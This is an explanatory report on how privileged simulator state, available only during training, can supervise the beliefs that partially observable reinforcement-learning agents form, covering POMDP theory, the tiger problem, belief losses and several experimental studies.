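# Privileged State as Training-Only Supervision for Agent Beliefs

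## What is an agent's belief, and what is privileged state?

Privileged state is information about an agent's environment that designers can use during training but that the agent lacks once deployed. An agent here is any program that chooses a series of actions and receives a numerical reward for the results, such as a robot controller, a game player, or a language model that uses software tools to complete a task. Most agents observe only part of their environment. A robot gripper that works by touch, for example, cannot see the object it is feeling for. The agent has to infer the rest from its past observations and actions, and researchers call this inference a belief when it takes the form of probabilities. A simulator holds every detail of the world it simulates. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by trial and reward, use that information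 to teach agents better beliefs, then deploy the agents without it.

### The model, and a tiger

The standard model of acting when part of the world is hidden is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It came out of operations research, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set out its theory for people working on artificial intelligence. A POMDP has six parts:

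- a set S of states, each a full description of the environment at one moment;
- a set A of actions;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a);
- a set Ω of observations;
- an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability that the agent observes o after action a has brought the environment to s′.

There is usually also a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. The agent's task is to maximize the expected sum of its discounted rewards. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the environment reached that state. Much of what follows relies on this assumption.

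The tiger problem is about the smallest interesting POMDP. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman introduced it in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* as a variation on an old puzzle, and the numbers here come from the 1998 paper. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. It can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. The reward is 10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening. Listening leaves the tiger where it is, and the agent hears a growl from the correct side with probability 0.85 and from the wrong side with probability 0.15. Once the agent opens a door, the tiger is placed behind a random door and the problem restarts.

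An agent that reacts only to its latest observation does badly in partially observable problems. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building, which would do the same thing at every corridor crossing that looks the same. To do better, the agent needs its history, the sequence of actions and observations so far. But the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time, as Nguyen, Daley and colleagues (2020) point out in *Belief-Grounded Networks for Accelerated Robot Learning under Partial Observability*. Nobody can write down the right action for each one, so the agent needs a summary of its history.

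### Updating a belief

The belief is that summary. It assigns to every state s the probability b(s) that the environment is in s, given the history. Before the first growl the agent's belief in the tiger problem is 0.5 for each side. After that, each action a and observation o turn the old belief b into a new belief b′ by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the predicted probability that the action led to s′. For each state s the environment might have been in, it multiplies the old belief in s by the probability that the action led from s to s′, then adds the results. The factor O(s′, a, o) corrects this prediction by how likely the agent was to observe o if the action led to s′. The denominator is the same for every s′ and only makes the new probabilities add up to one.

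In the tiger problem the prediction step changes nothing, because listening does not move the tiger. After one growl from the left, the probability that the tiger is on the left is

0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

and after a second growl from the left it is

0.85 × 0.85 / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) ≈ 0.97

If the second growl had come from the right, the two would have cancelled and the belief would have returned to 0.5. Each growl multiplies the odds in favour of its side by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, so the belief depends only on how many more growls have come from one side than from the other.

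The prediction step matters when actions change the state. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a corridor of four cells in which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. A step east moves the agent east with probability 0.9 and west otherwise, and a step into a wall leaves it in place. The agent starts out equally likely to be in cell 1, 2 or 4. After it steps east and does not see the goal, its belief is 0.10 for cell 1, 0.45 for cell 2 and 0.45 for cell 4. After it steps east again and still does not see the goal, its belief in cell 4 rises to about 0.74.

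### Why nothing else in the history matters

Statisticians call a summary sufficient when the full data would add nothing to it for the purpose at hand. The belief is a sufficient statistic for acting, and the reason is short. Suppose two different histories lead to the same belief b. Take any plan for the future, meaning a rule that fixes the next action and what to do after each possible observation. If the true state is s, the plan has some expected reward V(s), and by the Markov assumption that number does not depend on how the environment came to be in s. The agent does not know s, so for the agent the plan is worth the average

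V(b) = Σₛ b(s) V(s)

This sum depends on the history only through b, so every plan has the same value after both histories, and the same plan is best. The agent will not need the history later either, because the update rule uses only the previous belief, the last action and the last observation.

A cruder summary than the belief, such as the most probable state, would not be enough to choose the right action. The most probable state is "tiger on the left" after one growl from the left and also after two, but the agent should listen again after one and open the right door after two. If p is the probability that the tiger is on the left, the average reward for opening the right door is 10p − 100(1 − p), which is −45 at p = 0.5, −6.5 at p = 0.85 and about +6.7 at p = 0.97. Listening always gives a reward of −1. According to Kaelbling and colleagues, the best policy over a long run of games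 is to keep listening until the growls from one side outnumber those from the other by two. If listening were right only 65% of the time, the agent would have to wait for a lead of five. An agent that could see where the tiger was would open the other door without listening.

All of this holds for a correctly computed belief. Kaelbling and colleagues remark that a belief-based agent appears to earn reward merely for believing it is in a good state, and that only the correctness of the belief rules this out. A learned belief, which is a neural network's approximation, is not guaranteed to be correct. An agent whose learned belief jumps to 0.97 after a single growl will open the door expecting to gain 6.7, but will lose 6.5 on average.

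### What reward alone teaches

The exact belief update requires the functions T and O, which a learning agent usually does not have, and a sum over all states, which is infeasible when the states are many or continuous. Practical agents mostly use a recurrent network instead. The network keeps a vector of numbers as its memory and revises it after each action and observation, just as the belief update revises the belief. A recurrent network could in principle learn to store the belief in its memory, but it may not, because what it learns to store depends on the training signal, which is ordinarily reward.

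Training on reward teaches a network something about the belief. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained five kinds of recurrent network to predict the long-run reward of each action, and estimated how many bits of information the memory held about the exact belief. One task was a T-shaped maze in which a cue at the start tells the agent which way to turn at the far end. In a corridor of length 50 the belief contains about 6.7 bits, and no network that held fewer than 5 bits reached the best possible return. Information and return rose together during training, and the LSTM, a long-established design, did poorly on both. When the researchers added drifting variables that did not affect the reward, the networks' information about those variables fell as training went on. Reward therefore pushes a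 network to keep the part of the belief that helps it earn reward and to lose information about the rest. That is sensible for a fixed task, but less welcome if the task may change or if somebody wants to read the agent's belief to find out what it takes the world to be like.

An agent may fail to learn even the useful part of the belief. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the slow learning of history-based agents to the difficulty of extracting good features from the history with the reinforcement learning loss alone. The tiger problem illustrates this difficulty. An untrained agent that opens doors at random loses 45 each time on average, so the quickest improvement is to only listen, which loses 1 per step. But an agent that only listens receives the same reward whatever it hears, so the reward doesn't train it to count growls. An agent that does open doors gets 10 or −100, and has to work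 out from many such noisy rewards that its belief should have been 0.85.

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) tests this failure most directly, using small hidden machines with a few states each. At every step a symbol moves the machine to its next state. The agent picks the symbol about half the time, and otherwise it is chosen at random. The only reward comes at the end, if the machine has landed in an accepting state. A recurrent network could learn to track the state perfectly when it was trained on the state directly. When trained on reward, the same kind of network mostly failed on machines in which no symbol merges two states into one, so that the agent must keep a running count for the whole episode. On 86 of 103 such machines, a simple classifier reading the network's internal features achieved less than half of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common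 state. The same happened on 20 of 50 machines of other kinds. Allchin suggests that later random symbols obscure the connection between an early action and the final reward.

These machines are not quite belief problems, because the agent sees every symbol and the history therefore determines the state. The experiment tests whether the network can track the state, not whether it can weigh evidence. The results also depend on the training algorithm and budget. Still, a network that cannot keep count when the answer is certain seems unlikely to do better when it must also get the probabilities right.

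### Where privileged state comes from

Simulators are the most common source of privileged state. Nguyen and colleagues trained a touch-guided gripper in a simulator where the objects' positions were available, then ran the resulting policy on a real robot arm where they were not. Lambrechts (2025), in *Partial Observability and Asymmetric Observability*, adds extra sensors or viewpoints during training, the record of an episode seen in hindsight, and the observations of other agents. In the tiger game, for instance, opening a door reveals where the tiger is, so the designer can go back and label every earlier step with its location.

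Other agents' observations are a form of privileged state that matters most in teams. *Role of State in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Baisero, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, centralized training for decentralized execution, in which agents pool their observations during training and each acts on its own afterwards. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) treats the running total of an agent's rewards as privileged for agents that will receive no reward signal once deployed. The full true state is rarely available outside a simulator, and Lambrechts considers it too optimistic to assume that training always supplies it. "Privileged state" therefore covers any part of the true state that training can supply.

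Baisero stresses that only the belief, not the state, matters to an agent under partial observability, which makes it odd to use the state at all. When the agent has heard one growl from the left, the correct belief is 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, so a simulator that reports "left" gives an answer the agent has no grounds to be sure of. But the true state is a random draw from the belief, so among all games that begin with one growl from the left, the tiger is on the left in 85%.

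The general idea is older than its use in reinforcement learning. Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, proposed that a teacher should supplement labelled examples with explanations or comparisons that the learning machine will not have after training. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, date the underlying method to a 2006 text by Vapnik and give the example of classifying biopsy images. The machine must classify the image alone, but during training it also has the pathologist's written report. In one of the 2009 experiments, summarised by Gavrilov (2012) in *SVM+*, a machine learned to tell a handwritten 5 from an 8 in tiny images with the help of an expert's poetic descriptions of the digits, which were turned into scores for qualities such as aggressiveness and stability.

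The theory behind this concerned how quickly a learner's error falls as it sees more examples. Vapnik and Izmailov explain that if a perfect teacher could reveal how far the best possible rule misses each training example, the learner's error bound would shrink in inverse proportion to the number of examples instead of its square root, so about 320 examples would be as useful as 100,000. No real teacher knows these distances, and the practical gain depends on how well the teacher's extra information approximates them. Work on beliefs borrowed the idea of information available only in training more than it borrowed the mathematics. In Vapnik's scheme, the privileged information accompanies the right answer, whereas for an agent that learns to predict the hidden state, it is the right answer.

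Agent designers use privileged state in four main ways. They can make it a prediction target by adding a training objective, the belief loss, that scores the agent's belief against the truth. They can feed it to a critic, which estimates future reward during training, or to a world model, which predicts how the environment will change. *PIGDreamer* (2025) does both and switches off the privileged parts at deployment. Designers can also train a teacher that sees the state and a student that learns to copy the teacher's actions without seeing it. Or they can give the agent the state as an input and remove it before the agent has to act alone. This report focuses mainly on the prediction target, because it acts on the belief most directly, and uses the other three mostly as comparisons.

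## How does the true state train a belief the agent must later form without it?

Training can use the true state in the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, while the network that forms the belief reads only the history. The network therefore still has every input it relies on when the true state is unavailable at deployment.

### One step of training

Moreno, Humplik and colleagues describe a simple form of the method in *Neural belief states for partially observed domains*. A recurrent network processes the history step by step and summarizes it in a memory vector. A transformer can replace the recurrent network, using the whole history directly instead of carrying a memory forward. A smaller network called a prediction head then turns the vector into a probability distribution over states. In the tiger game, the head would output two probabilities, one for each door. The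 simulator supplies the true state, and the belief loss is high if the head gave that state a low probability.

Backpropagation computes how much each weight contributed to the loss, working from the head into the recurrent network and back through its earlier steps. The training algorithm then adjusts all these weights slightly. The head can output 0.85 after one growl and 0.97 after two only if the memory differs between the two histories, so the adjustments train the recurrent network to count growls. Meanwhile, the ordinary reinforcement learning loss trains the agent to earn reward.

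The true state provides a label at every step, whatever the agent does. The belief loss therefore trains the network to count growls from the first game, even while the agent only listens and the reward provides no useful training signal.

At execution, designers can delete the head or keep it as a readout. In the Belief-Grounded Networks of Nguyen and colleagues, the policy uses the features beneath the head but never the head's output. *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also discards its decoder, although that decoder predicts teammates' movements and rewards, not the full state. Moreno and colleagues instead used such a model as a readout to inspect an agent that played a Pac-Man-like game through a 5 × 5 window. They drew samples from the model to see where the agent's memory placed the enemies outside its view.

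### Why one true state per step is enough

The simulator supplies only the label "left" or "right", never the correct belief, which is 0.85 after one growl from the left. The network can still learn 0.85 from these labels if it is trained with the log loss, −ln b̂(s), where s is the true state and b̂(s) is the probability the head assigned to s.

Across all the games that share a given history, the true state is distributed according to the correct belief b, so the average log loss over these games is

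−Σₛ b(s) ln b̂(s)

Adding and subtracting Σₛ b(s) ln b(s) splits this into two parts:

−Σₛ b(s) ln b(s) + Σₛ b(s) ln [b(s) / b̂(s)] = H(b) + KL(b ‖ b̂)

H(b) is the entropy of the correct belief, a measure of how uncertain the state is given the history. The prediction b̂ does not appear in it, so no amount of training on that history can reduce it. KL(b ‖ b̂) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the prediction is from the correct belief. Because ln x is never greater than x − 1,

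−KL(b ‖ b̂) = Σₛ b(s) ln [b̂(s) / b(s)] ≤ Σₛ b̂(s) − Σₛ b(s) = 0

with equality only if b̂ and b are the same. The divergence is therefore never negative, and the average loss is lowest when the head outputs exactly the Bayesian belief.

The table works this out for the tiger after one growl from the left, in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms.

| Predicted probability of "left" | Loss if the tiger is on the left | Loss if it is on the right | Average loss |
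|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.85 | 0.16 | 1.90 | 0.42 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.49 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.70 |

A head that predicts 0.99 has a lower loss than one that predicts 0.85 in 85 games out of 100, but its higher loss in the other 15 outweighs that gain. On average, it does slightly worse than a head that has learned nothing and predicts 0.50. The lowest possible average loss after one growl is 0.42, so a belief loss that levels off well above zero is not a sign of failed training. This minimum depends on the history, and is 0.69 before the first growl and about 0.14 after two growls from the same side.

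The argument depends on the label being a sample from the correct belief. Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference*, explain why a simulator provides such labels automatically. In their setting, the hidden state is the task, which changes between episodes and is unknown to the agent, such as running at an undisclosed speed. The simulator draws a task and then generates a history from it, so the task is an exact sample from the distribution of tasks given that history, even when nobody can compute that distribution. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) uses the same fact outside reinforcement learning. Its transformer learns from many artificial datasets to predict a held-out example, and the training loss equals the average divergence from the Bayesian prediction plus a constant.

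The draw is fair only if the policy that collects the data doesn't see the state. The history includes the agent's actions, so the probability of a history in state s includes the probability of each action. If the policy acts on the history alone, that factor is the same for every s and cancels out of Bayes' rule. If the policy can see the tiger, the factor doesn't cancel, and a network could learn to infer the tiger's position from the agent's actions. That would be useless at execution, when the agent's actions reveal nothing about the tiger. Because the factor cancels for any policy that acts on the history alone, Humplik and colleagues can train the belief network on stored episodes from older versions of the policy.

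Old episodes may still cover the wrong histories. *Selecting Belief-State Approximations in Simulators with Latent States* (Jiang, 2025) covers how to choose the best of several approximate beliefs by comparing their samples with the simulator's hidden states. The guarantee holds on average over the histories that the data-collecting policy reaches. For a different policy, the error bound must be multiplied at each step of the history by the ratio of the new policy's action probability to the old one's. If the new policy always picks an action that the old one picked half the time, the bound doubles at every step, and after 20 steps it is about a million times larger. Jiang notes that the problem shrinks when the belief depends on the history only through a small summary, such as the lead in growls in the tiger game.

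The learned belief is also Bayesian only relative to the simulator. If the simulator puts the tiger on the left half the time, the network learns to give left a probability of 0.85 after one growl from the left. In a building where the tiger is on the left 80% of the time, the correct probability would be 0.96.

### What squared error does instead

A designer who wants a network to predict a position might use squared error, the squared distance between the predicted and the true position. Its average splits up too:

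E[(s − ŝ)²] = Var(s) + (ŝ − E[s])²

The variance does not depend on the prediction ŝ, so the minimum is at ŝ = E[s], the average state. In the four-cell corridor from the previous section, the belief after the first step east was 0.10 for cell 1 and 0.45 each for cells 2 and 4. The average is 0.10 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 4 = 2.8. The nearest cell is cell 3, the goal, which is the only cell where the agent cannot be. Similarly, if a robot is equally likely to be on either side of a wall, its predicted position would be inside the wall.

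*Mixture Density Networks* (1994) explains that the average gives only a very limited description of a continuous target, and that the average of several correct values may not be correct. Averaging loses nothing when the target is a class label, because the average is then the set of class probabilities.

Squared error is safe when it compares probabilities with a label written as ones and zeros, because the true probabilities then give the best average score. Statisticians call this loss the Brier score, and call any score with that property proper. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) describes how any proper score, including the log loss, splits into a divergence and a generalised entropy. For the Brier score, the divergence is the squared distance between the true and predicted probabilities, and the entropy is the Gini index (*Rethinking Early Stopping*, 2025).

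Both scores have their lowest average at a prediction of 0.85 in the tiger example, but log loss penalizes overconfidence more. If the prediction rises from 0.85 to 0.99, the average Brier score rises by 15%, from 0.255 to 0.294, while the average log loss rises by 65%. Log loss becomes infinite if the head gives the true state a probability of zero. The absolute difference between the predicted probability and the label is not a proper loss. Its average is lowest at a prediction of 1, so it would train the agent to be certain after a single growl.

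### Exact beliefs as targets

Nguyen and colleagues used the exact belief as the label instead of the true state. Their simulator computed it by running the Bayes update alongside the agent, and they trained the head on the cross-entropy between the exact belief and the predicted one. This is the average log loss derived above with the sum over states written out, and both kinds of label give the same minimum.

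Exact targets have the advantage of containing no noise. Suppose the head already predicts 0.85 after one growl. With an exact target, the gradient is zero. With sampled labels, "left" pushes the prediction up a little in 85% of games and "right" pushes it down harder in the other 15%, so the gradient is zero only on average. Estimating the probability to within about 0.01 from the labels alone takes roughly 1,300 games with that history.

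Exact belief targets have to be computed. Nguyen and colleagues made the update manageable by dividing the states and observations of their robot tasks into discrete cells, and they suggest approximate updates for continuous problems. A sampled label needs only the simulator's current state, which is available even when nobody can write the simulator down as a set of probabilities. Exact targets therefore make more sense for small problems, and sampled states for large ones.

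In *The Wasserstein Believer*, Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues (2023) use true states during training to learn a simplified model of the environment. They then train a belief network to match the result of applying Bayes' rule to the previous belief inside that model. This lets them prove bounds on how good the resulting beliefs are for estimating future reward, but the beliefs can only be as accurate as the learned model.

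Xiao (2026), in *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, proposes an objective that depends on targets of the exact kind. RWKV is a recurrent design that trains in parallel like a transformer but keeps a memory of fixed size. Xiao's agent converts this memory into a mean μ and an uncertainty Σ, on which its policy acts, and the privileged objective is

β_μ ‖μ − μ\*‖² + β_Σ ‖log Σ − log Σ\*‖²

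where μ\* and Σ\* are the mean and variance of the correct belief, or targets derived from the simulator, and the two β's are weights. Squared error is harmless here if the targets are exact, because the history then fixes them and there is nothing to average over. A single true state would not do as a target. It would still train the mean correctly, but one state has no variance for Σ to match.

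Xiao tried the objective on a small game in which the agent sees noisy readings of a hidden label, either −1 or +1, and must decide when to stop waiting and guess. The supervision did not help at the noise levels used in training, where return was 0.921 with it and 0.919 without it. At higher noise levels, return was 0.634 with supervision and 0.650 without it, and the average gap between the agent's confidence and its accuracy was 0.170 with supervision and 0.160 without it. These differences are about as large as the variation between the three training runs, so they are weak evidence of harm. Xiao suggests that the targets made the agent decide faster and fitted it too closely to the training conditions. That would fit the earlier point about the simulator, since a belief that is correct for mild noise is too confident when the noise gets worse.

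### What form the belief can take

The derivation assumes that the head can output any distribution. In practice, heads output distributions of a fixed form, so minimizing the log loss gives the distribution of that form closest to the correct belief, which can still differ noticeably from it.

A categorical distribution, with one probability per state, can represent any belief over a finite list of states. But the list grows quickly, and a state made of four digits has ten thousand possible values, so designers often predict each variable separately. Moreno and colleagues did this for Numpad, a task in which a rolling robot must discover a hidden sequence of up to four neighbouring tiles. Humplik and colleagues, who used a version of the same task, expected this shortcut to overestimate uncertainty. Suppose the evidence leaves two equally likely sequences, "1 then 2" and "2 then 3". Predicting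 each tile separately would give equal probability to 1 and 2 for the first tile, and to 2 and 3 for the second. Combining these predictions gives a probability of 0.25 each to "1 then 2", "2 then 3", "1 then 3" and "2 then 2", but the last two are impossible because neither is a step to a neighbouring tile.

For continuous states, the simplest choice is a Gaussian, a bell curve described by a mean and a variance. It has only one peak, so it cannot represent a belief that the state is near one of two values but not between them. Fitted to the corridor example, it would peak at 2.8, next to the goal. Squared error amounts to log loss with a fixed-width Gaussian, so it goes wrong in the same place. A mixture of Gaussians can have several peaks, but someone has to choose how many Gaussians to use. Avalos and colleagues criticise many earlier methods for assuming simple beliefs like a single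 Gaussian. They use a normalizing flow, which reshapes a simple distribution through a series of reversible steps, so the probability density of any state can still be computed.

A variational autoencoder samples from a complicated distribution by feeding random numbers and the history into a decoder network. *Learning Belief Representations for Partially Observable Deep RL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses one in its agent, Believer. Training maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood, so the guarantee above holds only approximately. The autoencoder also doesn't directly give the probability of a particular state. *On Diffusion Models for Multi-Agent Partial Observability* (2024) generates states from the history with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps. Errors in the trained network affect this process too.

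The number of samples the policy receives matters. A state with a probability of 5% will be missing from a set of ten samples about 60% of the time. A single sample is much worse. In the tiger game it will usually be "left" whether the belief is 0.85 or 0.97, so, like the most probable state, it does little to distinguish the two beliefs. Avalos and colleagues make this objection to an earlier method whose policy received only one sample. Wang and colleagues give their policy a set of samples, which a small network encodes one by one and then averages.

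An older method represents a belief as a set of weighted particles, each of which is a possible state. At every step, the algorithm moves each particle according to the transition function and multiplies its weight by the probability of the new observation in that state. Particles can represent a belief of any shape, but a state that no particle occupies has probability zero, and after many steps most of the weight may be concentrated on a few particles. A cruder version discards every simulated history that doesn't exactly match the real one. Jiang points out that the computation this requires grows exponentially with the length of the history. For a particular sequence of seven growls from the left and three from the right, only about one simulated game in 1,850 would match. Particle methods also need a model of the environment at execution, whereas a trained head needs only the history.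 Particles can still supply approximate targets for training the head in the simulator.

### Which parts of the state to predict

A simulator's full state can contain many details that are irrelevant to the task. Jiang shows that if the state includes variables that never affect what the agent observes, a method that compares beliefs over the state will reject a belief that gets those variables wrong, while one that compares predicted observations will ignore them. The belief loss compares beliefs over the state, so unless it is modified, it will use the network's capacity to predict whatever the simulator records, relevant or not.

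Wang and colleagues learn a compressed code for the state before they train the belief. They train the code to help predict rewards and its own next value, with a penalty on its information content that discourages repeating what the current observation already shows. The belief then predicts only the hidden, useful part of the state.

Humplik and colleagues compared different labels in their version of Numpad. The best label was the task description, which is the hidden sequence itself. The index number of the training task, a learned vector standing for that task, and the actions of an expert trained only on that task also helped, but less. This is probably because a description has structure that carries over to new tasks, which an arbitrary index number lacks.

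### Training the belief with the policy or before it

The most direct arrangement adds the belief loss to the reinforcement learning loss:

total loss = reinforcement learning loss + λ × belief loss

The weight λ sets how much the belief loss counts in training. If λ is too small, the agent learns almost entirely from reward, and if it is too large, the shared layers represent details of the state at the expense of what the policy needs. The right value depends on the scales of both losses, since the belief loss grows with the number of state variables and the other loss with the size of the rewards. Nguyen and colleagues add the two losses unweighted (λ = 1), separately for the actor, the network that chooses actions, and the critic, each of which has its own recurrent network and belief head. *SkyNet* (2026), a planning agent for games with hidden information, raises its weights gradually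 so that the extra objectives do not dominate early training. Its extra heads predict the winner and the players' finishing order rather than the hidden state.

Sharing one network between belief and policy saves computation and lets the belief loss improve the features the policy uses, but the two losses can push the same weights in different directions. Humplik and colleagues avoid this conflict by using a separate belief network. The actor and critic read its last hidden layer, but a stop-gradient, which makes backpropagation treat a value as a constant, prevents their losses from changing the belief network, so there is no λ to tune. They compared this design with one in which the belief loss shaped the actor's and critic's own layers through an extra head. The separate network did better, including on Numpad, where the agent has to remember events from more than 100 steps earlier.

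The stop-gradient prevents the policy's loss from training the belief network to remember anything the labels leave out. If the labels cover only the hidden task, the agent may still need to remember other things about the episode, so Humplik and colleagues often gave the actor and critic their own recurrent memories.

Because the gradients are separated, the belief and the policy don't have to be trained at the same time. Wang and colleagues first collect episodes from an agent that acts at random, label them with true states, and use them to train the state code and then the belief. Afterward, they train a policy, which treats the belief as a fixed part of its input and needs no memory of its own. The policy has a stable and informative input from the start, and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm for fully observable problems can train it.

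The weakness of training in stages is that a random agent reaches few of the histories that a skilled one will. In the tiger game, an agent that picks one of its three actions at random opens a door two times in three, so it hears five growls in a row in only one game out of 243. The belief for long histories would rest on very little data. Wang and colleagues therefore keep adjusting the belief model on new episodes while the policy learns. This changes the policy's input during training, which can destabilise learning, but they saw no sign of that in their experiments. Humplik and colleagues had a related problem. Their belief network did better on stored episodes than on fresh ones from the current policy, and they narrowed the gap by limiting how much information the network's recurrent layer could pass on. Avalos and colleagues update the environment model, the belief and the policy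 in turn throughout training, so that each learns from recent data.

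## Does supervision with the true state speed up learning?

Supervision with the true state speeds up learning in most experiments, and the gain is largest when the agent must remember something it would be slow to learn from reward alone. On easy tasks it makes little difference. Experiments between 2016 and 2023 established the effect on small tasks, and experiments from 2026 measured how it changes with difficulty.

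### From spotting enemies to finding objects by touch

In an early example, *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lample and Chaplot, 2016) trained an agent to fight the built-in opponents in the video game Doom using only the pixels on the screen. Convolutional layers extracted visual features from each frame and passed them to a recurrent network, which chose the actions. With reward as its only training signal, the agent fired constantly, which could hit an enemy that walked into its line of fire. A small penalty for using ammunition didn't stop this, and a large one stopped the agent from firing at all.

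Lample and Chaplot suspected that the agent could not reliably detect enemies. They changed the game engine to report whether an enemy was visible in each frame, and trained the convolutional layers to predict this while the whole network learned from reward. Detection accuracy reached 90% within a few hours, whereas full training took up to a week. After 65 hours, the agent's best kill-to-death ratio was above 4 with the extra label and below 2 without it.

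The label in Doom describes something a person could read off the screen, not anything hidden. The experiment shows that labels can train an agent's perception much faster than reward does, but it doesn't show that they can teach memory.

Lample and Chaplot got the gain only when the two objectives shared the convolutional layers. When a separate network predicted enemies and passed its predictions to the recurrent network, the agent did no better than the original. This seems to conflict with Humplik and colleagues' finding that a separate belief network worked better than a shared one. The results may differ because Humplik and colleagues' policy read a whole hidden layer, whereas the Doom policy received only the prediction, and knowing that an enemy is somewhere on the screen is not enough to aim at it.

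In 2020, Nguyen and colleagues ran the first full test of a belief loss, using their Belief-Grounded Networks. They started with four classic POMDPs. In Hallway and Hallway-2, a robot starts at a random place in a small building and must reach a goal, with unreliable movement and noisy sensors that detect only the surrounding walls. In the two versions of RockSample, a rover earns 10 for sampling a good rock, loses 10 for sampling a bad one, and earns 10 for leaving the area. It can check rocks from a distance, but its sensor is less accurate for rocks that are farther away.

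All the learning agents used the same algorithm. The table gives the average return of the final policies over ten random seeds. The last column shows the return of SARSOP, a planning program that is given the transition and observation functions, as a rough estimate of the best attainable return.

| Task | Number of states | History only | History with belief loss | Exact belief as input | SARSOP |
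|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 57 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Hallway-2 | 89 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| RockSample, 4 rocks | 257 | 7.79 | 14.14 | 13.94 | 17.75 |
| RockSample, 5 rocks | 807 | 6.23 | 14.71 | 15.22 | 19.20 |

In Hallway, the agent without the belief loss already came close to the planner, so there was little to gain. In Hallway-2, the belief loss more than tripled the return. In RockSample, the history-only agent earned a return of 6 to 8, about what a rover would earn by ignoring the rocks and driving to the exit, where the reward is 10 before discounting. The belief loss roughly doubled that return, but it was still well below the planner's. Hallway-2 was the only task in which agents whose critic saw the true state or the exact belief clearly beat the history-only agent.

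The other three tasks used a simulated robot finger that could be soft, to glide over objects, or stiff, to push or grasp them. The agent sensed the finger's position and angle but not the objects.

- In TopPlate, the agent had to grasp the top plate of a stack of one to ten plates without knowing the height of the stack.
- In TwoBumps-1D, it had to push the right-hand of two bumps without moving the left one.
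- In TwoBumps-2D, it had to touch two bumps on a 4 × 4 grid and then grasp the larger, judging their sizes by how far they bent the finger.

The reward was 1 for success and 0 for anything else.

Only the agent with the belief loss reached a perfect success rate on all three tasks. The agents that learned from history alone, or with a privileged critic, did badly and learned erratically. Nguyen and colleagues then ran the trained policies on a real robot arm without further training, and every policy succeeded every time.

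The robot's behaviour indicates that the policies had learned to track what they could not sense. In TwoBumps-1D, the finger sometimes passed one bump and reached the end of its range without finding another. It then turned back and pushed that bump, which had to be the right-hand one. In TopPlate, the finger normally climbed until it felt no plate, then went down a step to grasp the top one. If it touched a tenth plate, however, it grasped that plate at once because no stack was higher, so the network had to be counting its contacts.

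### Why an agent with the exact belief did worse

Most surprisingly, an agent whose actor and critic both received the exact belief did significantly worse on the robot tasks than the agent that only learned to predict it. The exact belief contains everything in the history that can help in making a decision, so the agent that received it had all the useful information.

Nguyen and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that the reward was zero until the agent completed a task. The agent that received the exact belief had no other training signal, so it learned nothing useful until its first success. The agent with the belief loss received a target at every step, and by the time it first succeeded, its network already had features that distinguished situations. In the classic tasks, where the two agents did about equally well, penalties and intermediate rewards gave the exact-belief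 agent more to learn from.

The second explanation is the form of the belief. In TwoBumps-1D, the belief included 225 probabilities, one for each arrangement of the bumps. The list doesn't show which arrangements are nearly the same and call for the same action, so a network has to learn this from reward. A recurrent network that reads the history can represent the same information in whatever form suits the task.

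Nguyen and colleagues tested the first explanation by adding the belief loss to the agent that already received the exact belief. The network could in principle predict the belief by copying its input, but the loss still trained its features. Adding the loss closed about half of the gap. They attribute the other half to the form of the input.

A newer study supports the second explanation. In *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026) compared encoders, which compress a set of weighted particles into a short vector for the policy, on eight tasks while keeping the particle filter and learning algorithm fixed. An encoder that reconstructed the belief well did not necessarily give the policy a good input. Pretraining the encoder on a task-related label helped a lot when the label captured what the decision depended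 on, but could do harm when the label discarded the uncertainty the agent needed to decide whether to gather more information.

### When information has a price

Some tasks are hard because the agent must give up reward for information before it has learned to use it. Wang and colleagues built a small example called Sphinx, in which an agent moves in a grid with three boxes. One box contains a reward of 1, but the agent cannot see which, and opening any box ends the episode. The agent can give up 0.2 of reward to ask a sphinx, which reveals the right box for one time step. An agent that asks, remembers the answer and opens that box earns 0.8, compared with an average of 0.33 for an agent that guesses.

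As described in the previous section, Wang and colleagues' agent, Believer, first learns a code for the hidden, useful part of the state, then a belief over these codes, and finally a policy that acts on the belief. When they compared learning speeds, they included the random episodes used in the first two phases.

They tested Believer with five random seeds on Sphinx and four other tasks:

- Lying Sphinx, in which an answer costs 0.05 but is random half the time;
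- NoisyTV Sphinx, which adds a border that flashes in random colours;
- Cookie, in which the agent presses a button and then searches three hidden corridors for the cookie that the button has produced;
- Escape Room, in which the agent has to find a portal in a large hazy room with the help of statues that point towards it.

Lying Sphinx requires the agent to weigh evidence, as the tiger problem does. If the random answers are spread evenly over the boxes, a single answer is right two times in three, and two answers that agree are right about 89% of the time.

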